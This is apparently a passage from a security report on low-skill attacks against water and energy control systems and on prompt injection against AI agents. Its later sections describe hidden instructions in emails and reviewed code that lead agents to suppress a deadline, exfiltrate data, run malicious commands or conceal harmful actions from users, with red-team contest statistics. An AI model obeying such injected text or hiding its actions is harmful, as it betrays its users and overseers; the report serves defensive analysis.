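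The council and the contractor at first thought the faults were normal problems with a new system. Engineers then recorded the radio traffic and concluded that a person was causing the faults. Staff limited the spills by correcting settings and attending to stations themselves, but D was long here, and the interference ended only with Boden's arrest. Police had stopped his car in April and found the equipment, and in 2001 a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

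Maroochy is the clearest early example of an attacker getting the physical effect he wanted. But Boden had learned what he needed for the attack in his old job, and cases that depend on inside knowledge are a poor guide to what amateurs can do.

### Łódź, 2008

In January 2008, police in Łódź, Poland, said that a 14-year-old boy had adapted a television remote control to switch the points on the city's tram tracks. Four trams derailed and twelve people were hurt. The boy had studied the network for some time and trespassed in tram depots to gather information and equipment.

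The public record is almost entirely press reports of what the police said, and no technical investigation has been published. If the account is right, the weakness was that a control signal could move the points with no check on who had sent it. Access led almost directly to the effect, because moving the points was itself the dangerous act, M was a matter of seconds, and no operator stood in between. The trams' low speed at junctions probably kept the injuries from being worse, and some drivers made emergency stops.

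In August 2023, people sent unauthorized radio signals that stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin, Poland. They could do this because the railway's radio system accepted commands without authentication. The command was an emergency stop, so the intruders could delay passengers but couldn't send a train anywhere unsafe. Services resumed within hours, and nobody was hurt.

### Oldsmar, 2021

On February 5, 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly saw the cursor move across his screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants add small amounts of this chemical, also called lye, to control acidity, but large amounts cause burns. The operator changed the setting back at once. Three days later the county sheriff announced that an intruder had got in through remote-access software, and news media around the world reported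 it as an attempt to poison a town of 15,000 people.

The Oldsmar incident may not have been an attack. Al Braithwaite, who was city manager at the time, said in 2023 that it was a "non-event" that lasted two minutes and that an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started it. Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter, so Oldsmar should not count as a confirmed intrusion. Investigators did, however, find poor security at the plant, including a shared password for remote access.

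The case still shows how much time a physical process can leave for correcting a mistake or an attack. The operator needed a few minutes at most to respond, while the sheriff estimated that the treated water would have taken at least 24 hours to reach anyone's tap. The plant also had sensors that should have raised an alarm before then.

### Aliquippa, 2023

On November 25, 2023, a controller from the Israeli company Unitronics shut down at a pumping station near Pittsburgh, and its screen displayed an anti-Israel message. The station belonged to the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa and maintained water pressure for two nearby townships. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water. TechRadar reported that CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian infrastructure, said such controllers were exposed to the internet with their default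 passwords still in place.

The attackers called themselves CyberAv3ngers and presented themselves as activists, but the US government says they belong to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and NSA, reports that the campaign compromised at least 75 devices and that the group replaced the controllers' valid programs with its own code. A hobbyist could have broken in, since the method was as basic as the 414s'. The most visible result was a slogan, but replacing the programs required someone who could program the controllers.

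Aliquippa's water utility kept its customers supplied by switching to manual operation, but not every utility could switch as quickly. Around the same time, an attack on the same make of equipment left about 180 households in County Mayo, Ireland, without water for two days.

### Muleshoe, 2024

On January 18, 2024, a water tank in Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. A group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) posted a video of someone changing settings on the control screens there and in nearby Abernathy. Muleshoe's officials took the system offline and ran it by hand. Hale Center, another town in the area, counted about 37,000 attempts to log in through its firewall in four days. It unplugged the system, and the attackers never got in.

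The physical effect was mild, because an overflowing tank wastes drinking water without making it unsafe. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two of CARR's members in July 2024, it put the loss from the two Texas towns at tens of thousands of gallons. The Treasury also said that CARR had briefly controlled the alarms and pumps of an American energy company's tanks, and that victims had so far avoided major damage because of the group's "lack of technical sophistication". This is one of the few official statements to attribute limited damage to the attackers' lack of skill, and the explanation seems right for Muleshoe, where the town noticed only after the tank was overflowing.

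### Bremanger, 2025

On April 7, 2025, someone fully opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast. The dam holds back water for a fish farm and produces no electricity. An extra 497 liters a second flowed out for about four hours before staff noticed and closed the valve. The owner suspected a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach over the internet.

The open valve released about 7.2 million extra liters over four hours. The riverbed could carry some 20,000 liters a second, and the extra flow used about 2.5 percent of that capacity. Only the riverbed's spare capacity prevented harm, since four hours is a slow response. The same delay could have mattered a great deal at a dam with a narrower channel and people living below it.

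A video of the dam's control panel, marked with the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared on the messaging service Telegram. In August 2025 the head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations were meant to spread fear. Newsday listed the dam attack with three others that European governments have linked to Russia. One of these, on a Danish water utility in 2024, left some houses without water. Danish officials said the intruder had changed the pump pressure and burst pipes, making it one of the few hacktivist cases in which equipment broke.

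The other two were attacks on a Swedish heating plant and on Polish heat and power plants, wind farms and solar farms in December 2025. The Polish plants supply heat to almost 500,000 customers, and Poland said the evidence pointed to hackers directly linked to Russian services. Because of its scale and coordination, the Polish operation belongs with state attacks, not with intrusions by strangers exploiting weak passwords. Grouping it with the fish-farm dam makes the dam incident look more important than it was.

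### The joint advisory of December 9, 2025

American agencies and their partners in thirteen other countries and at the EU's police and judicial agencies pulled together what they knew about such groups in FBI, CISA and NSA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025). They named four groups:

| Group | Origin, as the agencies describe it | Main activity |
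|---|---|---|
| Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) | Early 2022, probably with support from the GRU, Russian military intelligence | Flooding websites with traffic; control systems from late 2023 |
| NoName057(16) | March 2022, as a covert project of a youth-monitoring center set up for the Kremlin | Flooding websites with traffic |
| Z-Pentest | September 2024, by administrators of the first two groups | Intrusions into OT |
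| Sector16 | January 2025, by novices working with Z-Pentest | Claimed intrusions into US energy systems |

The groups attacked the water and wastewater, food and agriculture, and energy sectors. They got in through remote-desktop connections, which let a person control a computer from elsewhere, that owners had left open to the internet with default, weak or no passwords. They chose whichever victims they could reach. In many cases they looked up the victim only after leaving its system, and the agencies noted that they often named the wrong one as a result.

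Victims most often reported a temporary loss of view, in which operators could no longer see or adjust the process remotely and had to work the equipment by hand. An intruder can cause this simply by changing a password. Owners had to pay for downtime and for a programmer to restore the controller. The agencies recorded some physical damage but no injuries. They warned that further attacks could cause serious physical harm, and noted that the groups had been willing to attack occupied factories and community facilities.

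The agencies found that the groups had limited capabilities, "frequently misunderstanding the processes they aim to disrupt", and could not reliably predict what their changes would do. An intruder who does not understand a process will usually fail to cause the damage he wants, but he may also cause damage he did not intend. Intruders had cleared alarms, including some that were already sounding when they arrived, and clearing an alarm without knowing what it is for may be more dangerous than deliberately changing a value.

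### Boasts and confirmed effects

Outsiders have checked a few of the hacktivists' claims. In October 2023, CyberAv3ngers claimed to have broken into an Israeli power station, but the security company Kaspersky found that its supposed proof came from material another group had leaked in 2022. In March 2024, CARR claimed to have disrupted a hydroelectric dam in the French town of Courlon-sur-Yonne, but the newspaper *Le Monde* traced the group's video to a small water mill in Courlandon, a village in another part of the country.

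The attackers did get into the mill's systems but invented the importance of the intrusion, and this seems to be the common pattern. The FBI, CISA and NSA wrote that the groups regularly present minor incursions as major breaches. Even a recording of a screen going dark may mislead, because the operator may have switched off the device to get rid of the intruder.

A video of a control panel is therefore decent evidence that attackers gained access, but poor evidence that they had any effect. The people responsible for the equipment confirmed the overflow at Muleshoe and the open valve at Bremanger. The advisory contains no such confirmation of CARR's claims from late 2023 about a European wastewater plant and two American dairy farms, or of Sector16's claims about energy companies. Some of these claims may be true. Owners have little reason to come forward, so the lack of confirmation is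 weaker evidence against the claims than it would be if victims routinely reported attacks.

Groups may keep carrying out attacks that achieve so little because they want publicity. *Nation-State Targeting of Water Systems 2024–2026*, a report by the security company DomainTools, describes Iranian intrusions into water systems as visible signals and Russian ones as disruption and intimidation. A frightening video of a pump screen may serve either purpose almost as well as damaging the pump.

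### State support and skill

On the day of the advisory, the Justice Department announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a 33-year-old Ukrainian, for helping CARR and NoName057(16). It alleged that the GRU had "founded, funded, and directed" CARR. It also alleged that someone using an online name associated with at least one GRU officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and that this person's organization paid for criminal services. Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases, and trials were scheduled for February and April 2026.

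The alleged damage was also larger than in most earlier accounts. Prosecutors said attacks on public water systems in several states had spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water and damaged controls. They also said CARR attacked a meat processing plant in Los Angeles in November 2024, spoiling thousands of pounds of meat and causing a leak of ammonia, a toxic gas that many such plants use for refrigeration. If that is accurate, the leak was probably the most dangerous physical effect in any of the hacktivist cases. The announcement gave no details of how the leak started or who stopped it.

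One can argue from these charges that CARR was never a low-skill attacker, since a military intelligence service allegedly funded it and chose the types of target. The advisory identifies the GRU unit behind the group as Unit 74455, which Western governments also hold responsible for blackouts in Ukraine. On this view, the amateurs concealed the state's role, and a defender who plans only for amateurs has misjudged the opponent. *Dumb and Dumber* (Uren, 2025) likewise describes CARR and NoName057(16) as state-backed groups that the Russian government used for disruptive attacks.

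The support described in the charges paid for services such as subscriptions for flooding websites with traffic, which anyone can buy, and did not make CARR skilled. Nothing in the Justice Department's announcement suggests that the GRU told CARR about secret security flaws or supplied engineers who understood water treatment. The group had more than 100 members at times, some of them juveniles. NoName057(16)'s developers had some skill, but its volunteers needed almost none, even less than CARR's members. They downloaded a program that state employees had helped to write and earned cryptocurrency if they ranked high enough on a leaderboard.

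The two American accounts also disagree about Z-Pentest. The indictment treats it as another name for CARR, and so as a GRU creation. The advisory describes it as a separate group that CARR's administrators helped to found in September 2024 because they were unhappy with the GRU's support and funding. If the advisory is right, the attackers in the Los Angeles case, about two months later, may no longer have had GRU backing. Losing it would have made little difference, since Z-Pentest went on using CARR's methods.

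Judging by the tools and methods they used, these groups are low-skill attackers with state resources, at least in their OT intrusions. A state can still protect their members from arrest and direct them to targets in particular countries. An intelligence service that already has control-system specialists could also lend one to a hacktivist group, and outsiders might not be able to distinguish the group's next attack from its earlier ones until something broke.

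### Water utilities and a British generator, summer 2026

The largest wave of intrusions into American water systems came during a military conflict between the United States and Iran. The first reported attempts targeted at least 30 municipal systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, according to Akoto's *How hackers attack municipal water systems* (2026). Three days later, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). By then utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, and by early August twelve states were affected.

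The intruders reached controllers that owners had exposed to the internet, then changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes could not control it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. Loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The FBI and EPA found that the severity depended on the controller's model, its function and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. Losing a controller that only reported a tank's level was a nuisance, while losing one that ran a pump could affect supply. The intruders did not need to understand the process to lock out operators, and they may not have known which kind of controller they had hit.

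Staff in two Minnesota towns contained the damage. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that workers in Braham noticed a malfunction in the well feeding the water tower. They isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds about two days of water, and residents lost no service. Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, disconnected them from the cellular network and switched to manual operation.

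Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* notes that Minnesota issued no boil-water advisories, but that CISA reported such notices and long periods of manual operation elsewhere in the campaign. There was no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water.

CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in July. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) cautions that this figure is not a count of successful breaches or of separate utilities. Plymouth alone had 16 affected sites, so the number of utilities involved depends heavily on what CISA called a system. CISA did not establish that one attacker was behind every incident.

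American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As of late August, the government had not publicly blamed anyone for the July campaign. The stronger evidence for Iran's involvement is that the agencies had been tracking Iranian-affiliated attackers in the same kind of equipment since at least March. The wartime timing is weak evidence on its own, as it was in Solar Sunrise, and the lockouts were simple enough for amateurs to carry out.

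Those attackers had also gone much further than changing passwords. In an update four days before the Minnesota attacks, the FBI, CISA and NSA reported that the attackers had altered controllers' programs and the data on operators' screens. At one American victim, they kept the code that ran the equipment but added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. Their changes also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without alerting staff. A skilled attacker can narrow the gap between access and effect this way, by lengthening D, the time staff take to notice, until the physical margin runs out. The agencies recorded operational disruption and financial loss from the campaign.

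In November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed work of this kind to CyberAv3ngers. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the findings, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group had spent 18 months preparing to tamper with several makes of controller, and had moved from putting slogans on screens to rewriting control programs and faking readings. It still needed no secret flaw to get in, because the controllers were reachable from the internet. Three years after Aliquippa, CyberAv3ngers no longer fits the definition of a low-skill attacker, although a low-skill attacker could get in the same way.

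Unit 42 counted Britain's energy sector among the group's targets. In August, the Sunday Telegraph had reported that hackers linked to Iran shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The British government said the incident involved a small-scale generator and never put the wider energy system at risk (The Irish Times, 2026). SecurityWeek noted that other newspapers relied largely on the Telegraph's account and that official sources had said almost nothing. Neither the method nor the reason for the four-day shutdown is public, and the operator may have kept the plant off as a precaution. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Axios, 2026), an industry specialist said he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

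American officials also warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device involved in the water attacks. Before that, an intruder had used AI to help break into a Mexican water utility.

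## Prompt injection and agent hijacking, 2022 to 2026

In nearly all the cases so far, outsiders had to get into a system before they could misuse it. Prompt injection gives them another option, because an AI agent that reads their text is already logged in.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for almost 30 years. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, which may then expose or delete the database's records. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the visitor's answer separate from the command so that it can't become part of it.

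Language models have no such separation. A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text converted to numbers, and repeatedly calculates how likely each possible token is to come next:

P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ).

The operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₜ. Software can put markers around the email to label it as outside material, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the marked text differently. Training can make that tendency strong but cannot guarantee that it holds for every email.

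In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. If the hacker's story about the 2016 Justice Department login is true, the employee who lent him a code was a human confused deputy.

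Specialists disagree about whether the problem is permanent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the research Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader has a point, because the argument that models read all text as a single stream of tokens is strong for current models but doesn't rule out every future model.

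### From a message to an action

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to summarize the morning's mail and point out anything urgent. The agent's software adds the text of the unread messages to the model's input, after the operator's instructions and the manager's request. One message, an advertisement from a stranger, contains a passage written to look like an instruction to the agent. The model treats the passage as part of its job and proposes marking a message about a contract deadline as read. The software checks that the agent's account has permission to do this, then does it. The agent then writes a summary that leaves out the deadline, and the manager misses it.

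This example follows a test scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The attacker sent an email and did not break into any system. The agent used a permission that it needed for its ordinary work.

The chance that one such message does harm is a product of four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

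P(harm) = P(agent reads it) × P(model obeys) × P(permissions allow the action) × P(nobody stops it).

Most published tests focus on whether the model follows injected instructions. The testers make sure the agent reads the instructions and has the tool and permission it needs to carry out the harmful action. A real outsider has to get the instructions to the agent and can only hope that it has the necessary tool and permission.

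In a more familiar version of the mail example, the hidden text tells the agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that this theft works only if the agent can reach private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three prevents it. But the missed deadline did not require the agent to send anything out, and changing a pump's setting would not either. A rule designed to stop theft may therefore leave sabotage possible, which is the larger worry in operational technology (OT).

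### Early cases and the first government test

The British programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. The early examples were direct, meaning the attacker typed the text into the chatbot himself. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how the Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. This embarrassed Microsoft but put nobody else's data at risk, because Liu attacked the chatbot in his own session.

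In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues published the first academic account of indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the attacker leaves text where the model will later read it, such as on a web page or in an email, without interacting with the model directly. The victim is whoever is using the model when it reads the text. These attacks became more dangerous as developers connected models to mailboxes, files and command lines.

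*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests that American and British government testers ran on an agent using an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks from ETH Zurich covering office work, travel, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario, the agent received a legitimate task and came across text containing instructions for a malicious one. The testers counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the malicious task.

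AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The testers then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had not designed them for those settings.

The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11 percent mostly reflected how old the attacks were. Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, which improves its score on them even if a new attack would still work. A low attack success rate is good evidence of security only if the testers had the freedom, time and skill to adapt their attacks to the model. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which adaptive attackers easily got past defenses with a reported attack success rate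 of zero.

### The public contests

Two public contests have since produced much larger samples. The security company Gray Swan ran the first with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025 (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 anonymized models carry out any of 44 harmful behaviors. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or one in 29. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people took part, and successful attacks led to unauthorized data access and illegal financial transactions in the simulations.

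*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on the contest, describes the participants as expert red teamers, people who attack systems to test them. Despite the large number of participants, the contest is therefore better evidence of what motivated specialists can do than of what beginners can do.

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported a second contest, which covered only indirect injection. Participants tried to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents used business tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2 percent) succeeded.

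Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants defeated Opus 4.5 in 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the agency's account of the contest, also found no uniform link between capability and resistance. It suggested that buyers compare models' resistance before choosing one for an agent.

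The requirement to hide the attack lowered these rates considerably, though an attacker who wants to open a valve once may not care whether someone finds out afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. When Opus 4.5 acted harmfully, its reply passed the concealment test only about a quarter of the time.

In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to discover or guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems fair given how much the participants knew, but the rates exclude harmful actions that the agent failed to conceal, and longer attacks in which the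 attacker adapts to the agent's replies.

They also warn that even a low rate matters when an agent processes thousands of outside inputs a day, but the rate applies only to hostile inputs. If an agent reads 5,000 messages a day and ten of them contain attacks as good as those in the contest, a 0.5 percent success rate would produce one hijacking about every 20 days. With one such message a month, it would produce one about every 17 years.

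### Current models

The developers' own tests show progress since the contests. Schneier reported that in Anthropic's July 2026 tests, a single indirect attack succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 0.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8, and 3.1 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic benefits from a ranking that puts its own model first, but Claude models also did best in the 2026 contest, where participants did not know which model they were attacking.

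In OpenAI's tests, its models resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that the model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks in OpenAI's October tests. About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in the previous generation. A company that quotes only the direct figure for its agent omits the more relevant one, because an outsider usually cannot type into the agent's chat window.

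Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on the tasks, the attacks and the effort behind them as well as on the model. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June system card reported a rate of 0.41 percent for Claude Fable 5 when attackers adapted to coding agents and made 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8's rate on that test was 2.09 percent, about four times its rate for single attempts in the July figures.

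*FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on longer office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor's business is studying such threats, so it has a reason to emphasize them. But long tasks are closer to how companies use agents, and they give an agent more outside material to read.

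### Repeated attempts

As with break-ins, repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

So a model that resists 99 percent of attacks would probably fail against someone who could try 100 times. Real attempts are not independent, though, and tests that repeated their attacks found smaller increases than this formula predicts:

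| Model and tester | One attempt | Repeated attempts, as measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI, five tasks) | 57% | 80% in 25 | nearly 100% |

The likely reason is that success rates differ between tasks, which an average does not show. Suppose that half of all tasks are immune to an attacker's methods and that each attempt on the other half succeeds 2 percent of the time. The average is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the rest, so 100 attempts do no better than one. CAISI found large differences among its five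 malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files.

Attackers can also improve as they go, which raises their chances above what a fixed success rate implies. CAISI's testers raised their success rate from 11 to 81 percent by studying one model. To do this, an attacker needs to see the results of each attempt. Contest participants saw the agent's response immediately, while a stranger who emails a company's agent may see nothing. Repeated failures may also alert the defender. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining his text is likely to cause such failures.

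Many organizations use the same few models, so hijacking attempts on different organizations are not independent. An injected text that fails against one company's agent will probably fail against others that run the same model with similar tools, while one that works may work against many of them in the same week, until the developer changes the model. The total number of hijackings over a few years might be no higher than if the attempts were independent, but more of them would happen at once.

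### Whether the attack favors unskilled people

Prompt injection seems ideal for a low-skill attacker because he can write the attack in ordinary language, without writing code or understanding how memory or networks work. Sending it by email costs nothing. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, stresses that the attacker needs no access to government systems. An outside document or email is enough, and federal agencies process enormous numbers of both.

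But the attacker still needs a route to the agent. He has to know or guess that an agent will read what he sends, and that agent must have permission to do something he wants. An amateur who writes to a water utility's public address may reach a person, or an agent that can only sort complaints. He also needs some idea of what the agent's tools do. Contest participants received this information. CAISI's finding that attacks carried over to unfamiliar settings suggests that an attacker can succeed with less information, but its testers had written those attacks for a known model.

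The contest data suggest that inventing a good attack takes skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes in wording. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Each of the four largest families came from a single participant.

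Reusing an attack takes much less skill than devising one. After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against the others, but none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. An amateur who copies an attack therefore has a reasonable chance against a weakly defended model, but very little chance against a strong one unless the attack has already worked on it.

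This resembles the pattern that GAO described in 1996, in which experts write tools and people with little knowledge use them. But copied prompt injections are less dependable than copied software. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had first defeated, and a developer can change a hosted model overnight without waiting for customers to install a patch. The developer cannot do this for a downloaded model that runs on its owner's machines. The same stored attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an organization that stays on an old model may be much easier to attack. Part of that difference may arise because Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, so nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

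Prompt injection lowers the skill needed to exploit an agent's access more than it lowers the skill needed to find new ways to mislead the agent. The most exposed organizations use an older or weaker model, give it broad permissions and let it read text sent to a public address.

### Documented incidents and demonstrations

The public record contains more demonstrations than confirmed attacks. The best-known flaw in a widely used product is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. Cross notes that it let an attacker extract data by indirect injection without the user clicking anything. Researchers reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025 and said that no customers had been affected. No data theft using EchoLeak is publicly known.

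In July 2025, an outsider tampered with an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, inserting an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and said that no customer resources had been affected. The outsider exploited a weakness in how Amazon controlled changes to the software's public code, so an ordinary access control failed before the assistant was involved.

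FDD describes a related problem with agent add-ons. In February 2026 the security company Koi found that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons on ClawHub, a public marketplace, were malicious (nearly 8 percent). According to FDD, they gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach. A malicious add-on is more like ordinary malicious software than like a misleading email, because the user has to install it. FDD does not say how many people installed them.

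*Prompt Injections* (2026), published by CIS, cites public reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal information and enter networks. CIS, a nonprofit that advises American state and local governments on security, judges that the threat to those governments is probably increasing. Many local governments also run water systems, so the warning is relevant to OT. In the experiments behind *Agents of Chaos*, researchers tested agents with impersonation, social engineering and injected documents. In some of the eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners and gave them access they should not have had.

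The demonstration most directly relevant to national security came in 2026 from AI Now, an American research institute. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check outside software for security problems, a popular use among defenders. The material under review contained hidden instructions, and the agents ran malicious commands on the user's computer. The agents' built-in safeguards did not prevent this.

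One success shows that this can happen but not how often, and AI Now's summary gives no success rate to compare with the contest figures. Milanov and Khlaaf are also specialists, so their result is weak evidence of what amateurs can do.

AI Now advises organizations not to use AI agents in cyber defense, national security or critical infrastructure. The demonstration clearly supports a narrower rule, that an agent able to run commands on an important machine should not read untrusted material. A general ban is justified only if limits on an agent's permissions will not contain the damage. AI Now expects organizations to struggle with such limits and doubts that human approval will compensate, since busy people may approve whatever the agent proposes. Those concerns are reasonable, but the experiment did not test agents that read only trusted sources or agents that cannot run commands.

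### Military and OT agents

Neither AI Now nor FDD cites a case in which an outsider hijacked an agent that a military or infrastructure operator was using. AI Now bases its warning on commercial coding agents. FDD's main example of foreign hacking, a Chinese campaign called BRICKSTORM, used a conventional backdoor in business software. Their arguments that such a hijacking could happen are fairly strong wherever a military or utility uses the same commercial models and lets them read outside text.

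The lack of a cited case is weak evidence that none has occurred, since armed forces and utilities seldom publicize intrusions and a hijacking is harder to recognize than a break-in. The logs may contain only an authorized agent acting within its permissions, with no failed passwords or unfamiliar accounts. To find out why the agent acted as it did, an investigator would need a copy of everything it had read beforehand.

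## AI agents inside military and infrastructure networks, 2023 to 2026

The American military has published a good deal about how many models and agents it has connected to its networks, but very little about what those agents are allowed to do. Utilities have published less on both subjects.

### GenAI.mil

In August 2023 the Pentagon set up a task force to study generative AI. Over the next two years, Pentagon staff relied largely on experimental tools from military laboratories. James Mazol, a senior research official, said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

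On December 9, 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its roughly 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. The War Department (2025) announced that every tool on the platform was certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and for Impact Level 5, the highest cloud rating for unclassified data. The rating covers how a service stores and protects data, so it does not show that a model will ignore instructions hidden in a document.

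The launch was hasty. Staff saw a pop-up with a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI". According to Fortune (2026), a senior Army official and others in the official's office wondered whether an intruder had put it there. They were right to be suspicious, because an unannounced message with a link is what an attacker would send.

Google's AI agents began arriving on the Pentagon's unclassified networks in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). On April 23, Jacob Glassman, a defense official, said the platform had more than 1.2 million users, who had built 100,000 agents, apparently in about two weeks. At about 7,000 new agents a day, people probably could not have reviewed each one's permissions by hand.

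The figure of 100,000 agents can mislead because the department has not published a breakdown of what they can do. Glassman's one example of the platform's work, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, was a report to Congress. Many of the agents may be little more than saved instructions and a few reference files, and can only write text. Others may be able to send messages or change records, and a hundred of these could matter more to an attacker than all the rest.

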